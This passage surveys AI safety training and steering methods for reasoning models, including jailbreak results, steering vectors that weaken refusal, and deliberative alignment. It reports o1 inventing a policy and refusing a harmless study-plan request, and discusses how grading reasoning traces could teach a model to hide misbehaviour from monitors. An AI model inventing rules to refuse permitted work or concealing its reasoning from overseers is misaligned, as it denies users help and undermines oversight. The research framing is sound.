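The reminder accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. Adding the vector halved the remaining ASR on HarmBench but lowered it by only a few points on the other two sets. The F1 score on XSTest reflects both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, so an improvement in the first can hide an increase in the second. On the 4B model, adding the vector to the reminder lowered the score from 0.925 to 0.893. The drop probably reflects more refusals of harmless requests, since the vector reduced ASR on most of the other tests.

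Zheng and colleagues checked whether each trace contained words such as "harmful" or "illegal". With only the reminder, the 14B model's traces nearly always did, even in some cases where the model went on to comply. The vector narrowed this gap between mentioning harm and refusing. However, the check doesn't measure whether the trace itself is dangerous. A model could write that a request is illegal, work out how to do it and then refuse, and the check would not detect the harmful instructions in the trace.

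Constant steering can be less mild than this, and more elaborate steering doesn't always work better. In the same tests, AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method, left the 8B model's attack success rate on HarmBench at 36.3% and reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.8%.

### Reading the state during the trace

A method that reads only the prompt can't respond if the reasoning later goes wrong. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that hidden states during generation carry stronger and more stable signs of risk than the jailbreak prompt does, because they move gradually towards a risky region as the model writes.

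Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCompass*, use such signals in reasoning models. At various points in the trace, their software runs two short side branches. One extends the text so far with a safety-related phrase, the other with neutral filler of the same length. The difference between the resulting hidden states at the top layer gives a safety direction for that point in the trace. The safety score is the cosine similarity between the current state and this direction:

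cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When it falls below a threshold, SafeCompass inserts a sentence telling the model to assess the ethical implications and keep its response safe. SafeCompass therefore uses activations to decide when to intervene, but it intervenes by adding text. It resembles SafeThink, except that it uses the model's own hidden state instead of an outside scorer.

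The tests covered nine jailbreaks, and the models included Qwen3-8B and an 8B DeepSeek model. SafeCompass had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, and the paper's summary for general readers says it reduced successful attacks by up to 10 times. That figure does not separate reasoning traces from final answers. The researchers report negligible over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and attribute this to SafeCompass intervening in only 18.54% of cases. Inserting the sentence when the score was above the threshold did not significantly improve safety, which suggests that the score identifies when inserting it is useful.

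### Side effects on refusal

The hidden state encodes tone, format, confidence and much else, so a steering vector built for one purpose can accidentally change whether the model refuses a request. The main evidence for this comes from chat models without a reasoning stage.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then gave them 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Most shifts on plain requests were below 15 points, but steering a 14B Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its ASR from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a jailbreak. The traits' names were poor predictors of the effect on safety. For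 example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made models safer.

The overlap between a trait vector and the refusal direction was a better guide to how steering would affect ASR. For example, if the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the trait vector is v = (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is −0.6. Steering with α = 5 moves the state by (−3, 4), which strengthens the trait but also moves the state 3 units away from refusal. Under one of the jailbreaks, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on ASR in five of the six models, but almost none of it in the smallest.

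An obvious repair is to subtract the overlap:

v − (v · r)r

In the example, this subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), which has no component along the refusal direction. In the real models, it reduced the average shift in ASR by only about 15% to 25% in most cases. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the subtracted part. The overlap is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't fully explain the shift.

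Even steering vectors built entirely from harmless data can weaken safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make three models more willing to answer harmless requests and another to make them format answers as JSON, a standard data format. In Gemma-7B, the first vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But the steered models also complied with more of 400 harmful requests, and automated jailbreaks raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, in some cases to nearly 99%. The researchers attribute this to both vectors making a refusal less likely in the first few words, after which the model tends to continue as it began.

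Steering against over-refusal has a similar weakness, which ordinary tests can miss. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compared five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They designed the versions in their main comparison to preserve refusals of harmful requests. With the mean-difference vector, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 84%. Steering lowered its safety score from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests, but from 55% to 27% when jailbreak text preceded the same requests. All five methods reduced safety under jailbreaks on all four models, by 5 to 30 points. Even a method that explicitly removes the overlap with genuine refusal lowered Llama's score by 25 points.

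Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the hidden states of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. Steering that helps the model answer harmless requests therefore also helps it answer disguised harmful ones. The same shift is a problem for conditional steering based only on the prompt, because a disguised request may look safe and trigger no steering. Steering may still work despite this problem, since adaptive multi-principle steering reduced unsafe responses on test sets that included jailbreaks.

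### Why a vector moves some inputs the wrong way

A steering vector can also fail at its own task. Earlier work found that mean-difference vectors move behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a geometric explanation. They measure a vector by its loss:

L(v) = −log p(target word)

The target is a first word that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The researchers then compute the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to v. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as v changes. Small changes to v have small, consistent effects along flat directions, but later layers amplify changes along sharp directions by amounts that depend on the input. The same change in a sharp direction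 can therefore help on one prompt and backfire on another.

With invented numbers, let v = (0.98, 0.20), where the first direction is flat with curvature 1 and the second is sharp with curvature 100. The curvature term in the loss is

½ (1 × 0.98² + 100 × 0.20²) = ½ (0.96 + 4.00) = 2.48

The sharp part has 4% of the vector's squared length but contributes 81% of this term. In the real vectors, it typically made up 1% to 5% of the squared length. Steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, across 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

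The proposed correction, sharp removal, subtracts the part of v that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. In the example, this leaves (0.98, 0). Azizi and colleagues compared the original and corrected vectors on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the corrected vector did better in all 25 tests of generated text. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. A standard vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected vector raised it to 88–98%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62% without steering, 24–52% with the standard vector and 74–76% with the corrected one. Reversing the standard vector did not work as well as correcting it.

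The results are impressively consistent, but each test used only 50 responses, and the refusal counts relied mainly on keywords. Without steering, Mistral-7B's refusal rate was 12% by this method but 52% when a language model judged the responses. The correction can also help someone weaken refusal, because reversing a corrected vector does this more effectively than reversing the original. The responses were 80 to 150 tokens long, much shorter than most reasoning traces. On Qwen, the standard vector's effect on the model's word probabilities roughly doubled over a response, so steering errors could matter more in a long trace.

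## Training a model to reason from a written safety policy

Safety training usually relies on examples of good responses, so the model has to infer the rule behind them. The training data may contain a thousand refusals of weapons requests but not the rule that defines which requests to refuse. Deliberative alignment addresses this by training the model on reasoning that cites the written rules.

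### The procedure

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. A later OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, adds some detail. The process starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training:

1. Developers collect prompts and give each one a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. Every category has its own written policy.
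2. They add the relevant policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
3. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. With the policy available, the trace tends to cite the rules and apply them.
4. A judge, which is another model with access to the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard those that score badly.
5. The developers delete the policy and the instruction from the prompt but keep the trace and the answer.
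6. In SFT, the model learns to produce that trace and answer from the bare prompt.
7. In RL, the judge uses the policy to reward the model's good attempts.

Nobody has to write example traces or answers by hand, so developers can produce large amounts of data from a policy and a list of prompts.

Older methods also start from written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate responses according to guidelines, and in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model rates them according to a list of principles. These methods use the rules only to produce ratings or preferred answers, so the model being trained never learns the text of the rules. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reproduce the rules and apply them.

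### What deleting the policy does

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built an open version of the method and illustrate it with a request for a deceptive email. In shortened form, the training record changes like this:

| Part of the record | When the model generates it | When the model trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Privacy. Rule 1: refuse if the user wants to expose personal information. | Deleted |
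| Prompt | How to write a deceptive email to steal banking details? | Unchanged |
| Trace | This violates the privacy policy. Rule 1 requires a refusal. | Unchanged |
| Answer | A short refusal | Unchanged |

The trace now refers to a rule that appears nowhere in the prompt. SFT adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the target text:

loss = −log p(trace, answer | prompt)

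Suppose the trace includes the words "Rule 1 requires a refusal". With the policy still in the prompt, the model could copy them and might give them a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1 using natural logarithms. Without the policy, it might give them a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Training with the policy in the prompt would teach the model little, because it can already read the rule there. When the policy is removed, the model has to produce the rule from its weights, so training changes them until the rule is likely to appear without the policy.

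The model also has to learn which policy applies to a request. During data generation, the category label identifies the policy. After deployment, nobody labels the user's request, so the model must recognize that an email about banking details is a privacy matter before it can recall the privacy rules.

A model trained to recall a safety policy can recall it wrongly. In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reports using GPT-4o to check about 100,000 responses for deception. GPT-4o flagged 91 in which o1 had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be cheating. The flagged cases were only 0.09% of responses, but a check for deception could easily have missed other misremembered rules. A model with the policy in its prompt can also misapply a rule, but it has the wording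 available.

### OpenAI's results for o1

The system card compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a reasoning stage. Converted to error rates, the main results from December 2024 were:

| Test | Mistake counted | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | Unsafe response | 28.7% | 8% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | Unsafe response | 5.5% | 2% |
| XSTest | Harmless request refused | 7.6% | 6% |
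| Harmful requests with images | Unsafe response | 1% | 4% |
| Harmless requests with images | Harmless request refused | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe responses and refused fewer harmless requests. With images, it gave slightly more unsafe responses but almost stopped refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* later reported that GPT-4.5, another model without a reasoning stage, refused 69% of the same harmless image requests, so the problem had not simply gone away with newer models.

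A published reasoning trace from o1 shows how reasoning can help a model resist a jailbreak. A user asked how to take payments for a pornography site without the police being able to trace them. The user encoded the request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and told the model to respond without printing the decoded message. The model decoded the message, noted the aim of avoiding the police, recalled the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refused. A model that had only learned to associate certain English phrases with refusal would have had much less evidence that it should refuse the encoded request.

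These figures compare two products that differ in much more than safety training, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy. Some may have come simply from the ability to reason. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people had essentially designed the jailbreaks in these tests against models without such training. Attacks aimed at o1's way of reasoning could be more effective.

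OpenAI soon found that simply rewording a request could affect whether a model applied a safety rule it knew. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which had also had this training, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details. When the question read like an engineering specification, o3 treated it as a calculation and answered in full. When it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 cited the policy on weapons and refused.

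For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the SFT stage with the policy but changed the behaviour it taught and rewarded. Instead of choosing between compliance and refusal, the model could also give general guidance that left out dangerous details. In RL, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, and the reward was a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer gets 0 for safety and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A safe answer that points to professional standards might get 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7.

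Yuan and colleagues tested this change with two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT use, the new version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also over 1 point more helpful on a four-point scale. This is better evidence than a comparison of two products, but both versions learned to reason from a policy, so it only shows the effect of changing the reward and the permitted kinds of answer.

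### The same policy in the prompt and in the weights

A developer with a good safety policy could put it in every prompt instead of training the model on it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, tested both options on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote a safety guideline from a small set of harmful and harmless examples, then revised it four times using its own mistakes. The researchers kept the version that the model scored highest. They either put this guideline in the prompt or used it to generate training responses, then fine-tuned the model on those responses with the guideline removed from the prompts.

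They tested the models on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The score is the average of two percentages, harmful requests handled safely and harmless requests not refused:

| Safeguard | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Short safety prompt | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies | 89.6 | 92.8 |
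| Model's own guideline in the prompt | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Model's own guideline trained in with SFT (baseline plus reported gain) | 86.7 | 87.6 |

Training the guideline into the model gave about 60% of the benefit of putting it in the prompt for the smaller model, and two thirds for the larger one. For the 8B model, the sum of the two error rates fell from about 55% with no safeguard to 8% with the guideline in the prompt, but only to 27% with the guideline trained in. Even the short safety prompt did better than training. Putting the guideline in the prompt had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests, while training increased them somewhat.

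This is unusually direct evidence for the runtime option, because the model and the guideline are the same in both cases. But the training was very light, with one pass over 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples that changed only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). The researchers also trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, but SFT accounted for most of the benefit. OpenAI's method adds RL with a judge that can read the policy, and presumably uses far more data. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of training captures only part of the benefit of putting the policy in the prompt, but not how much of that benefit a large developer's training would miss.

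The content of the policy mattered in either case. The 4B model wrote a guideline to respond as usual to clearly fictional requests, which left a loophole for anyone who disguises a harmful request as a story. With this guideline in its prompt, the model scored 77.6 on WildJailbreak. With the 8B model's guideline, which called for refusal even in a fictional context, it scored 92.8. Deliberative alignment would train a loophole like the one in the 4B model's guideline into the weights, and the developer would have to retrain the model to close it.

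A policy in the prompt is easier to correct and can differ between customers. *Reasoning over Boundaries* addresses this variation with a benchmark of 103 specifications in five scenarios, and proposes having the model deliberate over the relevant ones at runtime. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) offers a compromise in which a second network turns a chosen set of policies into a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. The developer can then change the policies without repeating all of safety training or including them in every prompt.

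### STAR-1 and the quality of the examples

OpenAI did not release its training data. STAR-1 showed that a much smaller version of the method could work on open-weight models. Wang, Tu and colleagues began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving about 41,000. GPT-4o assigned these to eight safety categories, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category, based partly on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then read each request with its policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

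GPT-4o scored each example out of 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources. They used SFT alone, with no RL, and training an 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The developers tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across four safety benchmarks, the share of safe responses rose by an average of 40 percentage points. The gain was 54.5 points for the smallest model and 27.7 for the largest, which started out safer. Average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell by 1.1 points, though the 7B model lost 3 points and the 32B model gained 1.3. These are the developers' own tests, and the safety benchmarks do not measure refusals of harmless requests.

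The trained models refused too many harmless requests on XSTest, which is unsurprising because all 1,000 training requests were harmful. Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests with a similar structure, and added up to 915 of them, with helpful answers, to the training data. Averaged over two models, the over-refusal rate fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, while the share of unsafe responses on the safety benchmarks rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. This was a reasonable trade, but the models still refused more than one in five harmless requests.

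The quality of the examples made a large difference. The two smallest models averaged 11.9 points lower on safety when trained on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o rated lower than when trained on the best 1,000. With the best 1,000, they scored about 21 points higher than with all 40,000 examples in SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning does not cite explicit policies.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. Fine-tuning models on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 did little to improve their safety. The researchers identified five risky patterns that contributed to this failure, and safety improved substantially when they addressed these patterns while collecting the data. A response with a safe final answer can therefore still be a bad training example if the reasoning before it is poor. This fits the results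 of STAR-1, which also used DeepSeek-R1 but gave it a policy and discarded most of what it wrote.

### Whether rules generalize better than refusals

OpenAI argues for teaching rules directly because examples convey them inefficiently. A model that imitates refusals can learn to react to surface features, such as the word "bomb", and a jailbreak can remove those features while keeping the request. A rule against helping people commit crimes still applies when the wording changes. If the model can work out what the user wants, it can apply the rule to a kind of request it never saw in training.

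*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, provides evidence for part of this argument. Ordinary refusal training generalized poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks, but safety improved significantly when the researchers sampled more responses and selected the best one (best-of-N). The models could therefore produce safe responses to these attacks, but often failed to on a single attempt. In such cases, safety training needs to make existing knowledge easier to use, and reasoning is a plausible way to do that.

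A more direct test is to remove the reasoning from the training examples and keep the answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues did this with STAR-1, on reasoning models and on ordinary chat models. The figures are average percentages of safe responses on the four benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
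| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| Ordinary Llama 8B | 85.0 | 97.7 | 91.4 |

Training with reasoning helped all three reasoning models more than training on answers alone, but by very different amounts. Training on answers alone produced only a third of the full improvement in the 1.5B model, but 87% of it in the 8B reasoning model. As expected, including reasoning helped the 8B model most on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, it gave safe responses 92.8% of the time after training with reasoning and 82.8% after training on answers alone. On the plainer requests of JailbreakBench, the figures were 99% and 96%.

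The ordinary Llama model did better without the reasoning. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that training it to write in an unfamiliar style disrupted the safety it already had. The comparison also omits over-refusal, which matters because training on a thousand bare refusals could push a model towards refusing everything.

Even where reasoning helps, it may not need to be long. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long, complex reasoning did. This casts doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from careful deliberation. Briefly stating what the user wants and whether it is harmful might provide most of the benefit. Long deliberation could still matter for requests like the ROT13 one, where the model has to decode the message before it can apply any rule.

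*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) offers some support for the argument, using a different kind of training. Its method, SInternal, trains a model only to check whether its own answers are safe, never directly to refuse. The trained model resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models trained by competing methods, but did less well on harmful requests similar to the training data. This is roughly what we would expect if understanding why an answer is unsafe generalizes further than memorizing refusals. RL also produced stronger defences when it started from the SInternal model than when it started from the original model, which supports OpenAI's choice to use SFT before RL.

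More detailed rules are not always better. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared long, code-like policies with simple rules illustrated by cases. They studied open models, which they say typically lack the advanced reasoning of OpenAI's. Citing the detailed rules made the models consistently less helpful and only sometimes safer. Training with simple rules and cases gave safer behaviour that generalized better.

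The question about killing a Python process suggests why. If a policy prohibits instructions for killing and lists a dozen forbidden methods, a weak reasoner could match the word "kill" to the rule and refuse. A case in which someone asks how to kill a frozen program, with an explanation that nobody is harmed, shows that the rule is meant to prevent harm. The model can then apply the same reasoning to a question about killing weeds. Jin and colleagues based case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA) on this idea. Their method uses RL to train a model on safety reasoning that it generates itself. They report that CADA reduced harmful responses, successful attacks and over-refusal while preserving general usefulness.

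All of these tests measure whether a model follows a policy about what to answer. Mowshowitz argues that deliberative alignment suits an AI that shares its developers' aims but misapplies their rules, and that it would only make a misaligned AI better at doing the wrong thing. Researchers have since applied the method to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model.

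## Rewarding or correcting the steps of the reasoning in training

Deliberative alignment gives a model good reasoning to imitate, but the RL that follows may score only the answer. A refusal then gets full reward even if the reasoning before it contains a dangerous plan. Process supervision addresses this by scoring or correcting the reasoning as well.

### One score or several

Outcome supervision gives one reward, for the final answer. Process supervision adds up rewards for the steps:

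outcome: R = r(answer)

process: R = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step n)

Here r is the score a judge gives. The idea of rewarding reasoning steps comes from mathematics, where a model can reach the right result through a wrong step. Its best-known statement is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues.

Suppose a model receives the weapon request, reasons in four steps and refuses. The judge gives +1 for safe text and −1 for unsafe text:

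| Part | Content | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Notes that the user wants to injure a crowd | – | +1 |
| Step 2 | Lists the parts that the weapon would need | – | −1 |
| Step 3 | Recognizes that this would hurt people | – | +1 |
| Step 4 | Decides to refuse | – | +1 |
| Answer | Refuses | +1 | – |
| Total | | 1 | 2 |

The effect of these totals on training depends on the model's other attempts. A common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A second attempt might be identical except that the model considers who could get hurt in step 2. Under outcome supervision, both attempts get 1, which is also the average, so training favors neither. Under process supervision, they get 2 and 4, so training makes the first less likely and the second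 more likely. If the model had complied in a third attempt and scored −1, outcome supervision would have made both refusals more likely, including the one with the list of parts.

Training on the total score makes the whole first attempt less likely, including its sound refusal. A more precise method applies each score to its own step, so only step 2 becomes less likely.

### Judging a step by what follows it

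Labelling every step by hand is expensive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, avoid this by valuing a step according to the answers it leads to. They began with two ordinary chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and taught them to reason in titled steps, using about 20,000 responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in that form. Each model then generated its own training data through a tree search:

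1. From a partial trace, the model samples several possible next steps.
2. It continues from these steps to final answers.
3. It rates each answer for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), both from −1 to 1.
4. The software combines the two ratings into a reward and passes it back to every step on the way to that answer.
5. Where two next steps continue the same partial trace but have clearly different values, training favours the better one.

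The reward is

R = S × H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

Since H + 2 is always positive, safe answers score above unsafe ones. A bare refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 gets 1.5, while a safe and useful answer with H = 0.5 gets 2.5. Among unsafe answers, more helpful ones score lower. Detailed weapon instructions with S = −1 and H = 1 get −3, while useless ones with H = −1 get −1. The product that OpenAI used for GPT-5 gives both sets of instructions zero.

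The last stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is a step's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under a copy frozen before this stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better step gains probability relative to the worse one.

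The search values a step by the answers that follow it, regardless of whether the step itself is dangerous. In the weapon example, suppose that two out of three continuations from the list of parts end in a refusal worth 1.5 and the third ends in instructions worth −3. The list's average value is 0, well below that of a step from which the model always refuses. But if the model always refuses after listing the parts, the list gets the same value as a harmless step, and training does not discourage it. STAIR therefore discourages reasoning that leads to bad answers, but it can leave harmful text in the trace.

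After three rounds, the 8B Llama model's resistance to two strong jailbreaks on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.41 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is best. Its responses also won 39% of comparisons with GPT-4's on general requests, up from 26%. Zhang and colleagues reported that it refused 99% of XSTest's harmful requests, but not how often it refused the harmless ones. They also tried to reproduce deliberative alignment on an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.58 and 0.59 on the two jailbreaks, against 0.79 and 0.97 for STAIR. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's method, because the reproduction used SFT without RL and the two models differ.

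*SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also trains on pairs, but ranks them by a fixed rule. The researchers took 580 harmful requests with safe and unsafe responses and had other models write the reasoning behind each response. GPT-4o then split the unsafe reasoning into steps and wrote a safety reflection for each one. The rule ranks traces with earlier reflections higher, so a trace in which the model reconsiders after noting the user's aim beats one in which it first lists a weapon's parts. Nobody rates the steps themselves. The researchers tested ordinary language models for attack success rate, wrongful refusals and general ability. DPO on these pairs lowered the attack success rate well below that of models trained only on whole responses.

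### Training the start of the trace

Once a model has settled on refusing or complying, later steps rarely change the outcome, so some researchers concentrate on the opening. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, found that safety analysis thins out as jailbreaks become more elaborate. With Qwen3-1.7B, they counted how much of each trace concerned safety:

| Complexity of the harmful prompt | Share in traces that led to refusal | Share in traces that led to compliance | ASR |
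|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 27% | 9% |
| Medium | 42% | 19% | 36% |
| High | 25% | 6% | 58% |

They conclude that a complex prompt needs a longer safety analysis and prove a version of this in a simplified mathematical model. The counts alone are weaker evidence, because a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety anyway.

RAPO first uses SFT to make the model open every trace with a separate safety analysis. It then uses GRPO with two scores:

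reward = analysis score + answer score

A copy of the original model judges both the analysis and the answer. It first rates the prompt's complexity, then gives the analysis 1 if its depth suits that level, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it contains nothing relevant to safety. The answer gets 1 for refusing a harmful request or addressing a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. For the question about killing a Python process, one sentence noting that a process is software should be enough, and a page on the ethics of killing would lose a point.

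On Qwen3-8B, RAPO lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 62.3% to 7.4%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by 2.7 points. GRPO with only the answer score left ASR at 38.5% but raised wrongful refusals less, to 4.8%. Wei and colleagues also used automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to make it work, which succeeded 14% to 19% of the time on the two smaller models.

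The judges applied different standards. In the last round of training, the 1.7B Qwen judge rated 22% of its model's analyses as adequate, while a 1.5B DeepSeek judge gave that rating to 78%. The researchers attribute the gap to stricter judging by the Qwen models.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models usually restate the request and then write a sentence that sets the course for everything after it. Their method, *SafeKey*, targets this "key sentence". "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a refusal, whereas a sentence that starts on the task usually leads to compliance. The restatement often contains enough information for the model to recognize the danger, even when the model goes on to comply. The researchers took 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks and showed them, without the original prompt, to the model that had written them. It correctly judged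 80% of the requests to be unsafe.

SafeKey adds two objectives to SFT on the STAR-1 data:

loss = imitation loss + 0.2 × classifier loss + 0.2 × masked loss

For the classifier loss, two small classifiers predict from the model's hidden states whether the request is harmful. One reads the prompt and restatement together, and the other reads only the restatement. Training adjusts the model to make their predictions more accurate, and the researchers discard both classifiers afterwards. For the masked loss, the model must produce the key sentence from its restatement while the prompt is hidden. The "scores" here are therefore prediction errors against labelled examples. GPT-4o marked where each restatement ended, and the researchers corrected the difficult cases by hand.

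Zhou and colleagues measured the share of responses to which GPT-4o gave its highest harm score, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts. SafeKey lowered this share from 25.6% with SFT alone to 17.8% for the 7B model. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the drop, since the masked loss alone lowered the share only to 24.8%. But refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 22.8% to 29.6%, so the sum of the two error rates barely changed, falling from 48.4% to 47.4%. For the 14B model, the sum fell slightly more, from 30.2% to 27.9%. The researchers point out that borderline requests are rare in ordinary use, which is a fair defence of SafeKey, but elaborate jailbreaks are also rare in ordinary use.

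### What the steps add

Three of the methods allow a comparison between training on answers or whole responses and training that also uses the reasoning steps:

| Method and test | After the initial SFT | Answer or whole response | With scores or rankings for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR, Llama 8B, resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SaRO, Qwen2-7B, WildJailbreak ASR | 27.2% | 20.8% | 13.3% |
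| RAPO, Qwen3-1.7B, WildJailbreak ASR | 36.1% | 22.3% | 15.8% |

Step-level supervision helped every time. STAIR's comparison is the cleanest because it uses equal amounts of data from the same search trees, and it shows the smallest gain. Repeating the search with the improved model contributed much more, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.88. SaRO added step-level training to its training on whole responses, so some of its gain may come from training for longer. The developers reported all these figures themselves. In independent tests, Ri and colleagues found that methods of this kind mostly push models towards over-refusal without increasing real deliberation.

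RAPO also tested rewarding the analysis without the answer, which gave an ASR of 34.4%, compared with 36.1% after SFT alone. The model had learned to write safety analyses that were rated higher, but it still complied with jailbreaks almost as often. SaRO shows a similar gap between reasoning and behavior. GPT-4o found reflection and self-correction in 194 of 200 traces that the trained Llama model wrote for WildJailbreak prompts, yet the model's ASR on that benchmark was 13.75%. If those 200 traces are typical, the model reflected on safety and then complied anyway in at least one response in ten.

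### Reasoning that only looks safe

A judge that reads the trace can't distinguish a model that has stopped planning a weapon from one that is still planning it but has stopped writing the plan down, so both earn the same reward. Training can therefore teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, which makes the trace poorer evidence of what the model is about to do. Researchers call a trace's usefulness as evidence its monitorability. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that rewarding traces for seeming aligned could lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI's earlier experiments had shown that this can happen, and its policy is not to grade traces during RL.

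OpenAI explains the case for leaving the reasoning trace alone in its work on evaluating monitorability. A model that is never penalised for its reasoning has no incentive to disguise it, and RL favours whatever reasoning helps produce a good answer, which tends to be informative.

This objection applies most to RAPO, because its model can earn a point for the text of the analysis whatever the answer. An adequate analysis followed by weapon instructions gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a refusal with no safety analysis. In STAIR, the reward comes from the answer, so sounding careful doesn't raise a step's reward unless better answers follow. SaRO and SafeKey train on examples prepared in advance, which gives the model less opportunity to discover wording that a judge scores highly. The main tests in all four papers measure harmful text, refusals and general ability, not whether the trace still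 reveals misbehaviour.

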